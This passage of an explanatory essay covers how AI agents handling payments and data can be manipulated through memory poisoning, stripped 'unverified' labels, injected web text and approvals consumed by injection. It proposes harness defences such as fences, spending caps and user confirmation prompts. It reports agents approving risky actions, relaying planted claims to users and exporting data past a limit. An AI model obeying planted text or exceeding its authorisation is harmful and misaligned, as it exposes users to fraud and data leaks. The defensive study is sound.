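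This delays plumbers who are new or have changed banks, and an attacker could still exploit the process that adds entries to the record. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) shows how this can happen in an agent's memory. Someone planted a single statement that a user called Alice had become an administrator. The memory software mem0 stored it as a dated fact, and an agent later gave Alice access she shouldn't have had. SPA's stored labels are meant to prevent the same mistake with account numbers.

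Marking such entries "unverified" helps only if the mark stays attached. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, asked eleven models to approve or refuse risky actions. Each action came with a note saying that it was authorised but that nobody had verified this. When Hu removed the wording about verification, approvals rose from 5% to 60% with Llama 3.1 8B, and from 6% to 98.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some other models approved most actions even with the warning.

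A warning that a claim is unverified can be lost without an attacker removing it. In Hu's tests, models that shortened notes for an agent's memory lost the warning's meaning in 36% to 90% of cases. After the notes had gone through the full process of summarising and storage, three reviewing models approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions. Telling reviewers to distrust unverified claims didn't reliably fix this, because some still accepted them while others refused legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the verification status in a separate data field attached to the claim. Most of the tested models were small or old, but a separate field is sensible with any model because ordinary code can read the status without relying on a summary.

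#### A question to the user

The user may know something that no record contains, such as that the plumber mentioned a new bank last week. If not, the user can phone the plumber using a number from a printed quote or an earlier bill, since a number from the suspicious email would reach the fraudster. The corresponding rule in DeputyBench's payment tasks is to confirm new bank details through the contact channel already on file.

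This could settle all 20 remaining invoices, but it could take up to 20 phone calls. Agents also don't reliably start the process. In the authorisation benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, they consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so in only 8.3%. The harness should therefore require the agent to ask the user whenever an account is new.

An attacker can also put false claims into the question the user is asked. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) studied web pages with planted text that led browser agents to approve access the user's task never mentioned. A check at the online service blocked the approval, but the agent's closing summary could repeat the false claim to the user. A user who trusted that summary might then click the approve button themselves, and the service would receive a genuine approval from the account holder. The paper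 recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user, and that designers treat the agent's summary as containing text from the page. For a payment, the harness should likewise write the confirmation prompt itself.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes a design much like Countersign, in which the user's phone signs the exact tool call. According to its audit, none of ten common agent runtimes produces an approval record that an outside party, such as a bank, could verify. Installing such a system therefore takes extra work for now.

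The exact wording of an approval request matters even when the user answers it correctly. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a proof assistant to analyse small model agents. In one, the user approves a reply, but the approval covers any use of the sending tool. An injected instruction can use up that approval by sending private data to the attacker, and the harness then blocks the reply the user wanted. When the approval covers only the exact message, the attacker learns nothing new from the messages themselves, but an attacker who can also measure when they arrive could still learn whether the private data matches the approved reply.

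None of this helps a user who approves without checking whose account it is.

#### A cap on the damage

When no check can tell two cases apart, the harness can still limit the damage. The strictest way to do this, which Dongol calls a fence, is to withdraw dangerous tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted text and never restore them. Dongol proves that this prevents injected instructions from causing additional leaks, whatever the attacker writes, provided that each injection triggers a single call and whether the model follows the injection doesn't depend on secrets. If withdrawing the tools is a step in the agent's own plan, that step must come before the first untrusted text arrives, or an injected call can run while the tools are still available.

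For the tools it withdraws, a fence has the same effect as setting $p$ to zero. It stops every forged request, but also every genuine one that arrives after the agent starts reading. An assistant that lost its payment tool when it opened the plumber's email could never pay the invoice. Dongol's standard of security doesn't measure this loss of function. It compares the agent with one that has the same fence but never obeys planted text, so an agent that can do nothing passes. The proofs also cover only information leaks, not payments to the wrong account.

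A spending limit is less restrictive. If the harness allows at most £250 a day in payments to unconfirmed accounts, a £240 invoice can go through but a £24,000 one can't. A fraudster can still take £240, and one who knows the limit can keep within it every day and take up to £7,500 in a 30-day month. Delaying payments to new accounts reduces the loss further if the user reads the notification and can cancel, but it also delays payment to an honest plumber.

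A daily spending limit also depends on a complete count of what the agent has already spent. In one DeputyBench task, a company could export personal data on up to 100,000 people before further rules applied. The agents could see that the latest batch covered 8,000 people, but Zhao and Lin had hidden the total for the previous nine months. The agents exported the data anyway in 26 of 36 runs. Ordinary code should therefore keep the running total of payments and refuse any new payment if that total is missing.
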